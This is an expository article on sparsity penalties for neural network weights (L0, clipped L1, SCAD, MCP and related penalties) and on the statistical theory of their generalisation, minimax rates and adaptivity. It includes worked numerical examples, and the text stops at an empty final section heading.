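# Sparsity penalties on neural network weights: L0 and clipped L1 in the theory of generalisation and estimation

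## What does it mean to penalise the weights of a network?

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, and training chooses them so that the function fits a set of examples. Many networks have more weights than examples. *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2017) mentions AlexNet, an image classifier with 60 million weights and only 1.2 million training images. Such a network can fit its examples, including their errors, in many different ways, so training needs a way to choose among them. A sparsity penalty adds a positive amount to the training loss for every nonzero weight, so a weight is worth keeping only if it lowers the original loss by more than its penalty. Theorists study how fast the fitted network's error falls as the number of examples grows, and whether a penalty can make it fall as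 fast as any method could.

The idea comes from linear regression. Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, trace best subset selection, the search for the k input variables that give the best linear fit, back to at least 1967. In the 1970s statisticians began to add a penalty for each variable instead of fixing k. Mallows's Cp (1973) measures the squared error of the fit in units of the noise variance and adds 2 for each coefficient (the formula is given in *Scalable branch-and-bound model selection with non-monotonic criteria*, 2025). The Bayesian information criterion (1978) uses a penalty of log n per coefficient, where n is the number of observations. Both require a search over subsets, which quickly becomes unmanageable as the number of variables grows. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage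 and Selection via the Lasso*, also objected that a small change in the data can produce a very different subset. His lasso penalises the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients (the L1 norm), which sets some of them exactly to zero and shrinks the rest. Later penalties, including SCAD and MCP, also set some coefficients to zero but avoid shrinking the large ones. The penalties in the theory of deep networks are derived from these.

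### The network and its weights

A feed-forward network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix W and adds a vector b of constants, the biases. Every layer but the last then applies a fixed non-linear function to each result. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, ρ(z) = max(z, 0). With two hidden layers the whole network is

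f(x) = W₃ ρ(W₂ ρ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

and more layers repeat the pattern. Since ρ consists of two straight pieces, f is piecewise linear in x.

The depth L is the number of hidden layers, the width N is the largest number of nodes in any of them, and d is the number of inputs. Stacking all the matrices and biases into one long list gives the weight vector θ, and "weight" from here on includes the biases. A network with d = 4, L = 2 and three nodes in each hidden layer has 15 + 12 + 4 = 31 weights. With d = 10, L = 5 and 100 nodes per layer the number is 41,601. The L0 norm ‖θ‖₀ counts how many of them are not zero. (It is not strictly a norm, since doubling every weight leaves it unchanged.)

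A theorem must specify which networks it covers. Ohn and Kim (2020), in *Nonconvex Sparse Regularization for Deep Neural Networks and its Optimality*, use the class NN(L, N, B, F), which contains all networks with depth at most L, width at most N, and weights and outputs bounded in absolute value by B and F respectively. Adding the condition ‖θ‖₀ ≤ S gives the smaller class NN(L, N, B, F, S). Schmidt-Hieber takes B = 1, arguing that trained weights are seldom large in practice.

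### Two measures of error

The standard setting is nonparametric regression. The data are n independent pairs of an input X in the cube [0,1]^d and a response

Y = f₀(X) + ε,

where f₀ is the unknown true function and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ², independent of X. "Nonparametric" means that nobody assumes a formula for f₀ with a fixed list of coefficients, only some general property such as smoothness.

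The empirical risk of a network f is its average loss on the training data, here (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))². Its expected loss is the average of (Y − f(X))² over new pairs, which works out as σ² + E(f(X) − f₀(X))². Even f₀ itself has expected loss σ², because nothing predicts the noise. Two differences now matter:

- excess risk = expected loss of f − expected loss of f₀ = E(f(X) − f₀(X))²
- generalisation gap = expected loss of f − empirical risk of f

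A network can have a large excess risk and no generalisation gap, or a large gap and almost no excess risk. Take one input, uniform on [0,1], with f₀(x) = 6x − 3 and standard normal noise. A network whose weights are all zero always outputs 0. Its expected loss is 4, of which 1 is noise and 3 is excess risk. Its weights were chosen without using the data, so its empirical risk is also 4 on average, and its average gap is zero. Now take a network that follows 6x − 3 except for n extremely narrow spikes, one at each training point, that reach the noisy response there. Its empirical risk is 0. A new input almost never lands on a spike, so the expected loss is about 1, the excess risk is close to 0 and the gap is about 1.

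There is a connection all the same. Suppose f̂ minimises the empirical risk over some class of networks. Its empirical risk is then no higher than that of the best network in the class, and averaging over training sets gives

excess risk of f̂ ≤ generalisation gap of f̂ + smallest excess risk in the class.

So a bound on the gap helps with the excess risk only if the class also contains something close to f₀.

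"Generalization" refers to different quantities in different papers. *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (Nong and Ledent, 2026) bounds the gap defined above, with a loss suited to classification. *Adaptive Deep Learning for Nonlinear Time Series Models* (Kurisu, Fukami and Koike, 2022) uses "generalization error" for the mean squared distance to f₀, which is the excess risk.

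### Constraint and penalty

There are two ways to ask for a sparse network. The sparsity-constrained estimator solves

minimise the empirical risk over NN(L, N, B, F), subject to ‖θ‖₀ ≤ S,

and the sparse-penalised estimator solves

minimise the empirical risk + λ × penalty(θ) over NN(L, N, B, F).

The penalty may be ‖θ‖₀ itself or a continuous approximation such as the clipped L1 norm, in which very small weights count in proportion to their size and all others count fully. The penalty strength λ is the amount that each fully counted weight adds to the objective.

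The spiky network illustrates the effect of the penalty. The line 6x − 3 needs three non-zero weights: one into a hidden node, one out of it, and an output bias. Each spike needs three more hidden nodes and nine more non-zero weights, assuming that B is large enough to allow steep slopes. A spike at training point i lowers the empirical risk by εᵢ²/n and adds 9λ to the penalty, so it reduces their sum only if εᵢ² exceeds 9nλ. The largest of n squared noise values is roughly 2 log n, so any λ comfortably above 2 log n/(9n) rules out every spike of this kind. Any λ below 1 keeps the three useful weights, because together they reduce the loss from 4 to 1. With n = 10,000, the range between these two bounds is about 0.0002 to 1.

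The logarithm is there because a search over many possible spikes finds the points with the worst noise. The same problem arises in linear regression. *Discussion of "Least angle regression" by Efron et al* argues that Mallows's penalty, 2kσ² for k variables, is too small when searching over all subsets, and that the penalty needs a term of about 2kσ² log(n/k).

For the lasso, the penalised and constrained problems are equivalent because, as Hastie and colleagues note, convex duality matches each limit on the L1 norm with a penalty strength. For the L0 norm, the match holds in only one direction. If a penalised solution has S non-zero weights, it also solves the constrained problem with that S, because a better network of the same size would have a lower penalised objective. But some values of S may not correspond to any λ. In the running example, with one hidden layer and enough data for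 the noise to average out, the lowest loss is 4 with no non-zero weights, 4 with one, 3.25 with two and 1 with three. With a penalty of λ per weight, the minimum is at three weights when λ is below 1 and at none when λ is above 1, so no λ gives a solution with one or two. Networks are prone to such jumps because a weight into a hidden node has no effect without a weight out of it.

For linear least squares, the relationship between the penalised and constrained problems is known in detail. Nikolova, in *Relationship between the optimal solutions of least squares regularized with L0-norm*, proved that the two are always at least partially equivalent. The range of the penalty parameter λ splits into intervals, and within each interval the penalised solutions coincide with the constrained solutions for one sparsity level. The two problems are fully equivalent only in some cases. Zhang and Li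 (2016), in *On optimal solutions of the constrained ℓ₀ regularization and its penalty problem*, also found that the set of penalised solutions stays fixed over intervals of λ and changes abruptly between them.

The constraint is also used in practice. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models at OpenAI under a limit on ‖θ‖₀ to make models that people could understand. After each training step they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero, a heuristic that is not guaranteed to find the constrained minimum. Their sparsest models kept about 1 weight in 1000. At a fixed total size, sparser models predicted text less well.

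Two other kinds of sparsity are easy to confuse with weight sparsity. In activation sparsity, the activations (the outputs of hidden nodes) are mostly zero, while the weights are not. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, put an L1 penalty on the activations of language models and made more than 99% of them zero with negligible loss of performance. But different inputs activate different nodes, so nearly every weight may still be used for some input, and ‖θ‖₀ need not fall. Mixture-of-experts models send each input through only a few of their components, but their weights are also dense, as Gao and colleagues point out.

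The other is pruning, in which engineers train a dense network and then delete weights. *ROSE* (2026) describes two well-known methods for language models that need no retraining. SparseGPT removes weights layer by layer and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate. Wanda ranks weights by combining their size with the activations they multiply, and leaves the ones it keeps unchanged. Other methods alternate deletion with further training, as *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) does at extreme sparsity. A pruned network is not the minimiser of a penalised loss, even if it has as few weights as a penalised network, so the theorems about sparse-penalised estimators do not automatically cover it.

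### How fast can the error fall?

If f₀ could be any function at all, data at some points would reveal nothing about its values elsewhere. The usual remedy is to assume that f₀ is smooth, and Hölder smoothness measures this with a single number α > 0. For α between 0 and 1, the values of f at two points differ by at most a constant times the distance between them to the power α. For larger α, f has bounded derivatives up to order m, the largest integer strictly below α, and the derivatives of order m obey the same kind of condition with exponent α − m. In one formula, f is α-smooth with radius R if

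Σ_{|k| ≤ m} sup |∂ᵏf| + Σ_{|k| = m} sup |∂ᵏf(x) − ∂ᵏf(x′)| / |x − x′|^(α−m) ≤ R,

where k lists how many times to differentiate in each input, |k| is the total, and the second supremum runs over pairs of distinct points. With α = 1 the function has limited slope. With α = 2 the slope itself changes at a limited speed.

The minimax rate is the fastest speed at which any method's worst-case excess risk over such a class can fall as n grows. For α-smooth functions of d inputs it is

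n^(-2α/(2α+d)),

a result that *Robust nonparametric regression based on deep ReLU neural networks* (2023) credits to Stone (1982). A crude method shows where the exponent comes from, at least for α up to 1. Cut the input cube into small cubes of side h and predict the average response in each. Within a small cube f₀ varies by about h^α, which contributes h^(2α) to the squared error. Each small cube holds about nh^d observations, so averaging leaves noise of about 1/(nh^d). Smaller cubes reduce the first term and inflate the second. The two balance at h = n^(-1/(2α+d)), where both equal the minimax rate.

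With α = 2, d = 4 and n = 10,000, the rate is 10,000^(-1/2) = 0.01. With d = 40 it is 10,000^(-1/11), about 0.43, and reaching 0.01 would take 10²² observations. This is the curse of dimensionality. Using a neural network is not enough to avoid it, but networks can avoid it when f₀ has more structure. If f₀ is a sum of 40 functions of one input each, all with α = 2, Schmidt-Hieber shows that sparse networks attain the exponent for d = 1, and the rate at n = 10,000 drops to about 0.0006.

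A rate describes how quickly error falls with more data, but these figures are not forecasts of actual error. Rates leave out constants, and most theorems for networks reach the minimax rate only up to a power of log n. Schmidt-Hieber's bound includes a factor of log³ n, which is about 780 at n = 10,000.

A sparsity constraint achieves the best rate only with the right S, the number of non-zero weights. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a suitable network with S non-zero weights can approximate an α-smooth function of d variables with a squared error of about S^(-2α/d), and fitting those weights to n noisy observations adds an error of about S/n. The two errors balance when S = n^(d/(2α+d)). For d = 4 and n = 10,000, that means about 100 weights if α = 2 and about 460 if α = 1. Choosing S for α = 1 when the true value is α = 2 gives a rate of n^(-1/3) instead of n^(-1/2), or 0.046 instead of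 0.01. In practice the right S is unknown, because α is a property of the unknown function.

An estimator is adaptive if it reaches the minimax rate for many classes of target, here for many values of α, without requiring the correct class as an input. The sparsity-constrained estimator with S fixed in advance is not adaptive. Schmidt-Hieber remarked in 2017 that a penalty proportional to the number of non-zero weights might conceivably adapt, given the right λ, and left the question to future work. Ohn and Kim proved that the estimator with a clipped L1 penalty is adaptive, up to logarithmic factors, when the penalty strength and clipping threshold are set without knowing α.

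## Why does the number of non-zero weights control the error?

The balance between S/n and S^(-2α/d) rests on two separate arguments. The first counts the different functions that a network with S non-zero weights can represent, and this count limits how much noise the network can fit. The second shows how to construct a sparse network close to any given smooth function. Neither argument depends on the training method.

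### Counting the functions in the class

Start with a class of only M functions, and let f̂ be the one with the lowest empirical risk. Write ‖g‖ₙ² for the average of g(Xᵢ)² over the training inputs. Since f̂ fits the data at least as well as any other f in the class, substituting Yᵢ = f₀(Xᵢ) + εᵢ and rearranging gives

‖f̂ − f₀‖ₙ² ≤ ‖f − f₀‖ₙ² + (2/n) Σ εᵢ(f̂(Xᵢ) − f(Xᵢ)).

The last term is the trouble. For a function fixed in advance it averages to zero, but f̂ depends on the noise and tends to be the candidate that happens to match it. The number of candidates limits how good the match can be. With standard normal noise, each candidate's correlation with the noise, suitably scaled, is a standard normal variable, and the largest of M squared standard normals is on average at most 3 log M + 1. Let R be the average of ‖f̂ − f₀‖ₙ² over training sets and A the same quantity for the best fixed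 candidate. Then

R ≤ A + 2√(R(3 log M + 1)/n).

The noise term contains √R, so it shrinks as f̂ approaches f₀. Because 2√(Rc) is at most R/2 + 2c, the inequality implies R ≤ 2A + 4(3 log M + 1)/n. Choosing among M functions therefore adds a term of order (log M)/n to the bound, which is much smaller than the √((log M)/n) that a cruder argument gives. A similar calculation extends the bound from the training inputs to new ones if the functions are bounded.

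The class of networks is infinite, so the proof replaces it with a finite list of functions, chosen so that every network in the class is within δ of one of them at every input. The covering number is the length of the shortest such list, and its logarithm replaces log M. With δ = 1/n, substituting a nearby function from the list for a network adds negligible error.

To list the sparse networks, we have to specify which weights are non-zero and what their values are. The network from the previous section has ten inputs, five hidden layers of 100 nodes and 41,601 weights. If we allow 100 of these weights to be non-zero, there are about 10³⁰⁴ ways to choose them, but the natural logarithm of this number is only about 700, or 7 for each non-zero weight. In general, a network with T weights has at most T^S possible sets of S non-zero weights, and the logarithm of the number of sets is at most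 S log T.

For the values, round each non-zero weight to a grid. Ohn and Kim show how fine the grid must be: if no weight moves by more than η, the output moves by at most

(L+1)((N+1)B)^(L+1) η.

The power arises because a node adds up to N inputs, each multiplied by a weight of size at most B, so every layer can enlarge a disturbance by a factor of about NB, and the layers compound. Keeping the output within δ thus requires an extremely fine grid in a deep network. But the number of grid points also enters through its logarithm, which turns the power L+1 into a factor. Adding the two counts gives, for B ≥ 1 and N at least as large as d,

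log covering number ≤ 2S(L+1) log((L+1)(N+1)B/δ).

S and the depth multiply the bound, while the width and the largest weight appear only inside the logarithm. In the example, with B = 1 and δ = 1/10,000, the bound is about 18,700. Doubling S doubles it. Doubling the width to 200 almost quadruples the total number of weights, to 163,201, but raises the bound by 4%. Allowing weights ten times as large raises it by 15%. If all 41,601 weights of the original network could be non-zero, the bound would be 416 times larger.

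Schmidt-Hieber removes the width from the bound altogether. A hidden node whose outgoing weights are all zero has no effect on the output, so a network with S non-zero weights never needs more than S nodes in a layer, and S can replace N inside the logarithm. This is how his theorem accommodates networks with far more weights than observations. For weights of size at most 1 and outputs of size at most F, his inequality has the form

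excess risk ≤ 4D² + 4Δ + C F² (S+1) log(n(S+1)^L d)/n,

where D is the smallest distance from f₀ to any network in the class, measured at the worst input, and C is a constant. Δ is the average amount by which the trained network's empirical risk exceeds the lowest possible in the class. For the sparsity-constrained estimator it is zero by definition. For a network trained by gradient descent nobody knows its size in general, and it cannot be argued away: Schmidt-Hieber also proves a lower bound, so that once Δ is well above the rate in the theorem, the excess risk is of the same order as Δ.

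The inequality holds for every n but is informative only for large n. In the example, with 10,000 observations, the last term is about 0.35 CF², and the constant C from Schmidt-Hieber's proof is more than 70. The bound is then above 20F², although the squared distance between two functions bounded by F is at most 4F². The argument does establish how the error scales with S.

### Approximating a smooth function with few weights

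A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and methods based on piecewise linear functions usually gain nothing from smoothness beyond α = 2. Depth gets around this, and the key is a network that squares its input. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, starts with the tooth function g, which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval [0,1] and falls back to 0 on the second. A few ReLU nodes compute it exactly. Applying g to its own output doubles the number of teeth, so after k applications there are 2^(k−1) of them. Call the result gₖ. Then

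x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/16 − … − gₘ(x)/4^m

coincides with x² at 2^m + 1 evenly spaced points and is linear between them, with an error of at most 4^(−m−1). Ten applications give an error below one in four million. The result has 1,024 linear pieces, and a network with a single hidden layer would need about a thousand nodes to produce them, because each node contributes only one bend. The deep network needs a handful of nodes in each of about ten layers. Yarotsky also proves that this advantage is unavoidable: with L hidden layers, any non-linear function with two continuous derivatives requires at least about ε^(-1/(2L)) nodes for an error of ε.

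A network that can square can also multiply, since xy = ((x+y)² − x² − y²)/2, and one that can multiply can compute polynomials. The rest is classical approximation theory. Place a grid of about M^d points in the input cube and take the Taylor polynomial of f₀ at each. Multiply each polynomial by a bump function that is zero away from its grid point, choosing the bumps so that they add up to 1 everywhere, and sum the products. For an α-smooth function the error is about M^(-α). An error of ε therefore needs about ε^(-d/α) grid points, and each product costs a further log(1/ε) weights for sufficiently accurate multiplication. The total is

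S ≈ ε^(-d/α) log(1/ε),

at a depth of about log(1/ε). With d = 4 and α = 2, an error of 0.1 (a squared error of 0.01) takes about 100 grid points.

Yarotsky's theorem covers whole-number smoothness and allows large weights. Schmidt-Hieber extends it to every smoothness α > 0 and keeps all weights between −1 and 1. To multiply a value by a large number, his networks copy it to many nodes and add the copies. The drawback is that the constants are large. His explicit bound on the number of non-zero weights includes the factor 141(d+α+1)^(3+d), which is about 116 million for d = 4 and α = 2. He did not try to make the constants small, but "about 100 weights" clearly describes how the number scales and can't be used to size a real network.

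Approximating every α-smooth function to within ε requires ε^(-d/α) non-zero weights, up to logarithmic factors. Schmidt-Hieber shows by contradiction that substantially fewer would not suffice. If they did, fitting such networks to data would give an error below the minimax rate, which is impossible.

### The minimax rate, with its logarithms

Now put the two parts together. Choosing S of order n^(d/(2α+d)) log n makes the squared approximation error about n^(-2α/(2α+d)), and the covering argument adds about S·L·(log n)/n. With L of order log n, the result is

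excess risk ≤ constant × n^(-2α/(2α+d)) log³ n.

One of the three logarithms comes from the additional weights needed for accurate multiplication, one from the depth, and one from the logarithm in the covering bound. Schmidt-Hieber suspects that they are an artefact of the proof.

S has to be of the right order, but the conditions on the rest of the architecture are loose. The depth must be at least a certain multiple of log n, which can be chosen knowing only an upper limit on α, and the width must be at least n.

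### Targets with more structure

The same argument works for any class of functions that sparse networks approximate well. If approximating a function to within ε takes about ε^(-κ) non-zero weights, balancing ε² against S/n gives a rate of n^(-2/(2+κ)), up to logarithms, so a smaller κ gives a faster rate. For α-smooth functions κ is d/α, which grows with the dimension d, and this causes the curse of dimensionality.

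Schmidt-Hieber's main result concerns composition-structured functions, which one can compute in a sequence of simpler steps:

f₀ = g_q ∘ … ∘ g₁ ∘ g₀.

Each step gᵢ may have many outputs, but each output depends on at most tᵢ variables and is αᵢ-smooth. The rate is that of the hardest step, the largest over i of

n^(-2αᵢ*/(2αᵢ*+tᵢ)), where αᵢ* = αᵢ × min(αᵢ₊₁, 1) × … × min(α_q, 1).

The exponent depends on tᵢ rather than on the number of inputs d. The effective smoothness αᵢ* accounts for how later steps change an error made at step i. A later function with smoothness of at least 1 multiplies a small error by at most a constant. One with smoothness 1/2, such as a square root near zero, can turn an error of 0.0001 into 0.01, so the earlier step has to be more accurate. Schmidt-Hieber also proves that no method can improve on this rate, apart from logarithmic factors, as long as no step depends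 on more variables than the number of original inputs or the number of outputs from any earlier step.

An additive model, f₀(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), is the simplest case. The first step applies the d separate functions, each to a single variable, so t₀ = 1. The second step adds the results. It depends on d variables, but a sum is infinitely smooth, so one may assign it any smoothness. Assigning it αd (or 2, if that is larger) makes its rate at least as fast as that of the first step, and the whole function has the rate

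n^(-2α/(2α+1)).

For 40 inputs, α = 2 and n = 10,000, the corresponding S before logarithms is 10,000^(1/5), or about 6, compared with about 4,300 for a general function of 40 inputs. Six weights are too few to represent 40 functions, but the rate treats the 40 as a constant and so leaves it out. A fairer count is about 6 weights for each function, or 250 in all, which is still far fewer than 4,300.

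The person fitting the network needs to know the right S, but not that f₀ is additive. Some older methods cannot exploit such hidden structure. Schmidt-Hieber compares networks with wavelet series estimators, which represent f₀ as a sum of fixed localised waves and estimate their coefficients, on functions of the form h(x₁ + … + x_d), where h has smoothness α ≤ 1. Up to a factor of log³ n, the networks achieve the rate for a single input, n^(-2α/(2α+1)), while the wavelets can do no better than n^(-2α/(2α+d)). With α = 1, d = 10 and n = 10,000, the two rates are 0.002 and 0.2, but the log³ n factor is large enough to cancel the networks' advantage at this sample size. Ignoring other constants, the upper bound on the networks' error falls below the lower bound for wavelets only at about 25 million observations.

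Recent theory still builds on the composition assumption. Zhang, Shi and Zhou (2025), in *Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, apply it to the probability that an input belongs to one of two classes. They derive the minimax rate for the excess misclassification error, which again does not depend on d, and show that ReLU networks trained with the hinge loss attain it up to logarithms. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Deep learning with missing data*, study regression with missing inputs. With d inputs, there are 2^d possible patterns of missing values. They assume that these patterns fall into groups within which the best predictor behaves similarly and has a compositional form. Their estimator typically attains the same minimax rate, up to logarithms, as if the groups were known in advance.

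Functions with jumps are a different kind of target. A piecewise smooth function is α-smooth within each of several regions but may jump at the boundaries, as the brightness of a photograph does at the edge of an object. Each boundary is itself the graph of a β-smooth function of d − 1 variables. Imaizumi and Fukumizu, in *Deep Neural Networks Learn Non-Smooth Functions Effectively* (2018), proved that networks attain the minimax rate for this class, again up to logarithms. The rate is the slower of

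n^(-2α/(2α+d)) and n^(-β/(β+d−1)),

the first for the regions and the second for the boundaries. With two inputs and α = β = 2 both are n^(-2/3), so the jumps do not slow the rate at all. With rougher boundaries, β = 1, the rate drops to n^(-1/2). A network imitates a jump with a very steep slope, so here the largest allowed weight B has to grow with n. That is cheap, because B appears only inside the logarithm of the covering bound.

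Imaizumi and Fukumizu also showed that linear estimators are inefficient for such functions. A linear estimator, such as kernel ridge regression, predicts with a weighted sum of the observed responses, where the weights depend only on the inputs. Suzuki (2018), in *Adaptivity of deep ReLU network for learning in Besov and mixed smooth Besov spaces*, similarly showed that deep networks attain the minimax rate over Besov spaces and outperform every linear estimator there. These spaces include the Hölder classes and also functions that are smooth in some places and rough in others. Deep networks also avoid the curse of dimensionality for Besov functions with mixed smoothness, a stronger condition on how the function varies in several inputs jointly. The "adaptivity" in Suzuki's title refers to adapting to smoothness that varies across the input space. His estimator still requires knowledge of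 the function class, and Ohn and Kim list it among the non-adaptive results.

### The right S depends on the unknown smoothness

The weakness of all these theorems is that the right S depends on the unknown α. For α-smooth functions, it is about n^(d/(2α+d)) log n. In the earlier example with n = 10,000 and d = 4, n^(d/(2α+d)) is about 464 for α = 1, 100 for α = 2 and 22 for α = 4. Multiplying by log n, about 9, gives roughly 4,300, 920 and 200 weights.

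The table shows the sum of the two errors, S^(-2α/d) + S/n, for each combination of S and the true α. It omits constants and logarithms, so only comparisons within a column mean much.

| S | true α = 1 | true α = 2 | true α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.218 | 0.049 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 0.110 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 464 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 0.046 |

If S is too small, the network cannot approximate the function well. With 22 weights and α = 1, the error is more than twice what it would be with 464 weights, and nearly all of it is approximation error. If S is too large, the network fits noise. With 464 weights and α = 4, the error is about eleven times what it would be with 22, even though this function is the easiest of the three. Using the formula with the wrong α also makes the error fall more slowly as n grows. Assuming α = 4 when the true value is 1 changes the rate from n^(-1/3) to n^(-1/6),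 and assuming α = 1 when the true value is 4 changes it from n^(-2/3) to n^(-1/3). Both mistakes halve the exponent, so the relative loss grows with n.

For composition-structured functions, the right S depends on the smoothness of every step and the number of variables each step uses, which are even harder to know. A natural remedy is to fit networks with several values of S and keep the one that predicts best on held-out data. But each fit requires a search over sets of non-zero weights, and the small network above has 10³⁰⁴ such sets for S = 100 alone. Ohn and Kim call this search computationally intractable, and knowing α does not make it tractable.

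## Why replace the L0 norm with a clipped or smoothed penalty?

Searching over sets of non-zero weights is hard even for a linear function. Natarajan proved in 1995 that it is NP-hard to find the linear fit with the fewest non-zero coefficients among those whose residual is below a given size. This means that no algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time unless P = NP. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2015) prove a related result for the penalised problem in *Strong NP-Hardness for Sparse Optimization with Concave Penalty Functions*. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an objective within about λ√d of the minimum, where d is the number of coefficients. For 10,000 coefficients, that margin is about the penalty on 100 non-zero ones.

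The L0 penalty also has no effect on the steps gradient descent takes. It jumps from 0 to λ as a weight leaves zero and is flat everywhere else, so its derivative is zero at every non-zero weight. For example, reducing a weight from 0.001 to 0.0001 leaves the penalty unchanged. Gradient descent therefore takes the same steps on the penalised loss as on the original loss, and those steps almost never make a weight exactly zero. Dicker, Huang and Lin (2013), in *Variable Selection and Estimation with the Seamless-L0 Penalty*, name the discontinuity at zero as one of the main obstacles to using L0 in regression.

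### Shrinkage under the L1 norm

The obvious replacement is the L1 penalty, λ Σ|θⱼ|, which is continuous. *Structured Sparsity of Convolutional Neural Networks via Nonconvex Sparse Group Regularization* describes it as the tightest convex relaxation of L0. More exactly, for a weight between −B and B, the largest convex function that never exceeds its L0 count is |θ|/B.

A problem with a single weight shows the drawback. Choose θ to minimise

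(θ − z)²/2 + π(θ),

where z is the value that fits the data best and π is the penalty. Fan and Li (2001), in *Variable Selection via Nonconcave Penalized Likelihood and its Oracle Properties*, use this problem because a linear regression with orthonormal inputs splits into one copy of it per coefficient. Under L0 there are only two candidates: θ = 0, with an objective of z²/2, and θ = z, with an objective of λ. The solution keeps z unchanged if |z| > √(2λ) and otherwise sets it to zero (hard thresholding). Under L1, for positive z, the derivative θ − z + λ vanishes at θ = z − λ, so the solution is z − λ if z > λ and zero otherwise (soft thresholding). Every weight that survives is too small by λ, however large it is and however clearly the data support it.

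This bias also leads to the wrong choice of variables. When the lasso shrinks a large coefficient, part of that variable's effect stays in the residual, and correlated variables with no effect of their own can pick it up. A smaller λ reduces shrinkage but lets in more noise. Cun-Hui Zhang (2010), in *Nearly unbiased variable selection under minimax concave penalty*, simulated regressions with 300 observations and 200 correlated variables, of which 10, 20 or 40 had an effect. At a standard penalty level, the lasso picked exactly the right variables in 45%, 9% and 0% of runs. His own penalty, which stops growing for large coefficients, did so in 77%, 87% and 81%. Tuning λ for correct selection raised the lasso's success rate to 88% when 10 variables had an effect, but only to 1% when 40 did.

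For linear regression, one can defend this as a drawback worth accepting for convexity, which lets a computer find the lasso's exact minimum. The defence is weak for a network, because its loss is already non-convex in the weights. Even so, Ohn and Kim suspect that deep learning researchers prefer L1 partly because it is convex.

Fan and Li asked for three properties in a penalised estimator. It should be nearly unbiased when the true value is large, it should set small estimates to zero, and it should vary continuously with the data. In the one-weight problem all three depend on the function |θ| + π′(|θ|), where π′ is the slope of the penalty:

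- If π′ is zero for large weights, large estimates are left alone.
- If the minimum of |θ| + π′(|θ|) is positive, every z smaller than this minimum gives an estimate of exactly zero.
- If the minimum is at θ = 0, the estimate does not jump as z changes.

The L1 norm has the second and third properties but not the first. L0 has the first two but not the third.

### Penalties that level off

To leave large weights alone, a penalty has to become flat. To produce exact zeros without a jump in the penalty itself, it has to rise from zero with a positive slope. The clipped L1 penalty does this with two straight pieces,

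π(θ) = λ min(|θ|/τ, 1).

The clipped L1 penalty on a weight rises with the weight's absolute value, at slope λ/τ, until that value reaches the clipping threshold τ. Above τ, the penalty stays at λ. If τ equals the largest allowed absolute weight B, the total penalty is the L1 norm times λ/B. Lowering τ towards zero brings the total closer to λ times the L0 norm.

Fan and Li's SCAD penalty (smoothly clipped absolute deviation) flattens more gradually. Its slope is μ for weights up to μ, then falls linearly to zero at aμ, where a > 2. Beyond aμ, the penalty is constant at (a+1)μ²/2. Fan and Li recommend a = 3.7, which nearly minimised an average risk they computed and worked about as well in simulations as a value chosen from the data.

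The minimax concave penalty (MCP), which is the one in Cun-Hui Zhang's simulations, omits the first stretch. Its slope starts at μ and begins to fall at once, reaching zero at γμ:

μ|θ| − θ²/(2γ) for |θ| ≤ γμ, and γμ²/2 beyond.

The remaining two are smooth on each side of zero and never become completely flat. Dicker and colleagues' seamless L0 penalty, or SELO, is

(λ/log 2) log(1 + |θ|/(|θ| + τ)).

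The transformed L1 penalty is (a+1)|θ|/(a + |θ|), with a different parameter a > 0. It tends to the L0 count as a goes to zero and to |θ| as a goes to infinity. Ma, Miao and colleagues (2019) chose it for networks in *Transformed ℓ1 Regularization for Learning Sparse Deep Neural Networks*, partly because a single formula covers all weights and the one-weight problem has an explicit solution.

These definitions use different parameters, which makes them hard to compare. The table therefore gives each penalty as a fraction of λ, with u = |θ|/τ. Here λ is the height of the penalty, or the limit it approaches. For the first three penalties, τ is the point where the penalty becomes flat, while for the last two it only sets the scale.

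| Penalty | Formula | At τ/2 | At τ | At 10τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped L1 | min(u, 1) | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| SCAD, a = 3.7 | 2au/(a+1) up to u = 1/a, then (2a²u − a²u² − 1)/(a² − 1) up to u = 1, then 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 1 |
| MCP | 2u − u² up to u = 1, then 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| SELO | log(1 + u/(u+1))/log 2 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| Transformed L1 | u/(u+1) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

For MCP the conversion is μ = 2λ/τ and γ = τ²/(2λ). In its original form, with a > 2, a SCAD penalty that levels off at τ can't be higher than 3τ²/8. The theorems for networks need a τ far smaller than √λ, which puts the required height λ well above that limit, so SCAD needs an extra factor to set its height separately from its width.

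Kurisu and colleagues replaced the particular formula with two conditions on the penalty for a single weight:

1. π(0) = 0, and π(θ) does not decrease as |θ| grows.
2. π(θ) = λ whenever |θ| > τ.

Together they imply, for any weight vector,

λ × (number of weights larger than τ in size) ≤ total penalty ≤ λ‖θ‖₀.

The right-hand inequality implies that a sparse network's penalty is never larger than it would be under L0, so the sparse networks that approximate f₀ still have small penalties. The left-hand inequality implies that a network with a small penalty has few weights above τ. It may still have thousands of tiny weights, but setting them to zero hardly changes the output if τ is small enough.

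L0 meets both conditions, as do clipped L1, SCAD and MCP in the form given in the table. The L1 norm fails the second because it keeps growing. Kurisu and colleagues also list SELO as an example, but SELO and transformed L1 only approach λ, so strictly they fail the second condition too. This failure seems minor, because at any weight above τ, SELO is more than 0.58λ and transformed L1 is more than 0.5λ, so the left-hand inequality holds with a smaller constant. To apply the theorem as stated, one can rescale either penalty to equal λ at a chosen point and hold it constant from there.

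If λ stays fixed and τ goes to zero, all five penalties tend to L0. Under the first three, a non-zero weight adds exactly λ once τ falls below its magnitude. But the convergence is not uniform. However small τ is, a weight of τ/2 adds only λ/2 under clipped L1.

### A single weight, worked through

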